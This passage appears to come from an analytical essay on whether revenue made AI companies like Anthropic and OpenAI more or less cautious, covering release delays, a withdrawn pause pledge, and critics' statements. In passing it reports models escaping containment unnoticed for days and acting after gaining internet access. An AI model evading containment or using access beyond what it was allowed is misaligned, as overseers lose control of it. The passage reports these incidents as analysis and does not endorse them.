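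Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar at George Washington University, argued more broadly in *Money Will Kill ChatGPT's Magic* (2022) that the search for profit eventually decides what a new technology becomes, whatever its inventors intended. Anthropic's pause commitment fits this argument well, since the company made the promise when it had almost nothing to sell and withdrew it when sales were growing rapidly. The argument doesn't explain as well why Anthropic later kept its best model from most customers for at least nine weeks.

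Marketing is also an unlikely explanation for the more damaging disclosures. OpenAI had to tell the public that it had failed to contain its models and that staff had not noticed for days, which is unlikely to attract customers such as banks. The companies' pledges to slow down also worried some startups that depend on better models. But caution does help with recruitment. Amodei writes that many staff joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Competitors then tend to copy the practice, which he calls a "race to the top". Because good researchers are scarce, this gives companies a financial reason to be careful.

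#### The statement against Anthropic

The strongest public attack on this strategy came on 18 November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pause commitment. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included computer scientist Judea Pearl, psychologist Steven Pinker and physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

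Amodei's November essay is about Anthropic's strategy in general, but it includes a reply to this kind of criticism. He argues that a careful company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry and has more influence if it leads. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's example often has good effects on other companies but thinks even its best practices are far from sufficient. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can raise standards without being in first place. If that is true, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its good influence. Amodei would presumably reply that a leader has more influence, but nobody has measured how much more, or compared it with the danger Anthropic adds by speeding up the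 race.

The critics and defenders are partly answering different questions. Anthropic might be safer than any other frontier developer and still not be safe. A customer choosing a supplier only needs to compare the companies, but someone deciding whether any company should build a superintelligence needs to know how much danger remains, which can't be judged from a list of forgone sales.

### Whether revenue made the difference

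Delays became shorter as sales rose, as would be expected if revenue growth made companies less willing to slow down. OpenAI held back GPT-2 for nine months and Anthropic held back the first Claude for about seven, while the delays of 2026 lasted from two weeks to about four months. The withdrawal of the promise to pause unilaterally fits the same pattern.

If revenue instead gave companies the means to be careful, they should have accepted larger losses as they grew richer, and they did that too. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in early 2023, so by the discounting formula used earlier, a seven-month delay would have cost its shareholders about $0.3 billion. A six-week delay at a company worth $1.5 trillion costs about $24 billion. The delay Anthropic chose in 2026 was about a fifth as long, and each month of it cost nearly 400 times as much. The formula ignores customers who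 go to a competitor, which was the main loss in 2022, so the true difference is smaller. But the general pattern is what one would expect if companies had more money to spend on caution and the cost of each month of delay had risen even faster.

The length of a delay is also an imperfect measure of caution. Six weeks in late 2026, with AI doing much of the work, may allow more safety research than seven months did in 2022. But the models had become far more dangerous by then, which should have justified longer delays if nothing else had changed.

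The severity of the accidents explains which company paused in August 2026 better than either company's finances do. Anthropic could better afford a pause, with higher sales and much smaller losses than OpenAI, but OpenAI was the one that paused. OpenAI's models had caused the worst accident, while Anthropic's incidents were less serious and happened after somebody had mistakenly given its models internet access. Both of OpenAI's interruptions came within weeks of a security failure. Of the three slowdowns, only Anthropic's November delay was not prompted by an incident.

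That delay is the best evidence that having money helps companies be cautious. Anthropic made it less than two weeks after an IPO that left it with enough cash to ignore a bad quarter. But METR's findings, the statement by the Center for AI Safety and growing support in Congress for new restrictions all came in the same month, and any of them could have influenced the decision.

Every case from 2026 has the same difficulty. More capable models brought in more revenue, but they also caused more serious accidents and frightened more of the people who built them. A company that became more cautious as its sales grew may have been responding to the danger, and one that became less cautious may have been responding to closer competitors. Separating these effects would require two developers with similar dangers and rivals but very different sales, or one developer whose sales changed while the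 danger stayed the same. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn comes closest to the second case, but the company was still repairing its security after the September incident, and two months is too short to show whether weaker sales changed how it weighed a delay.
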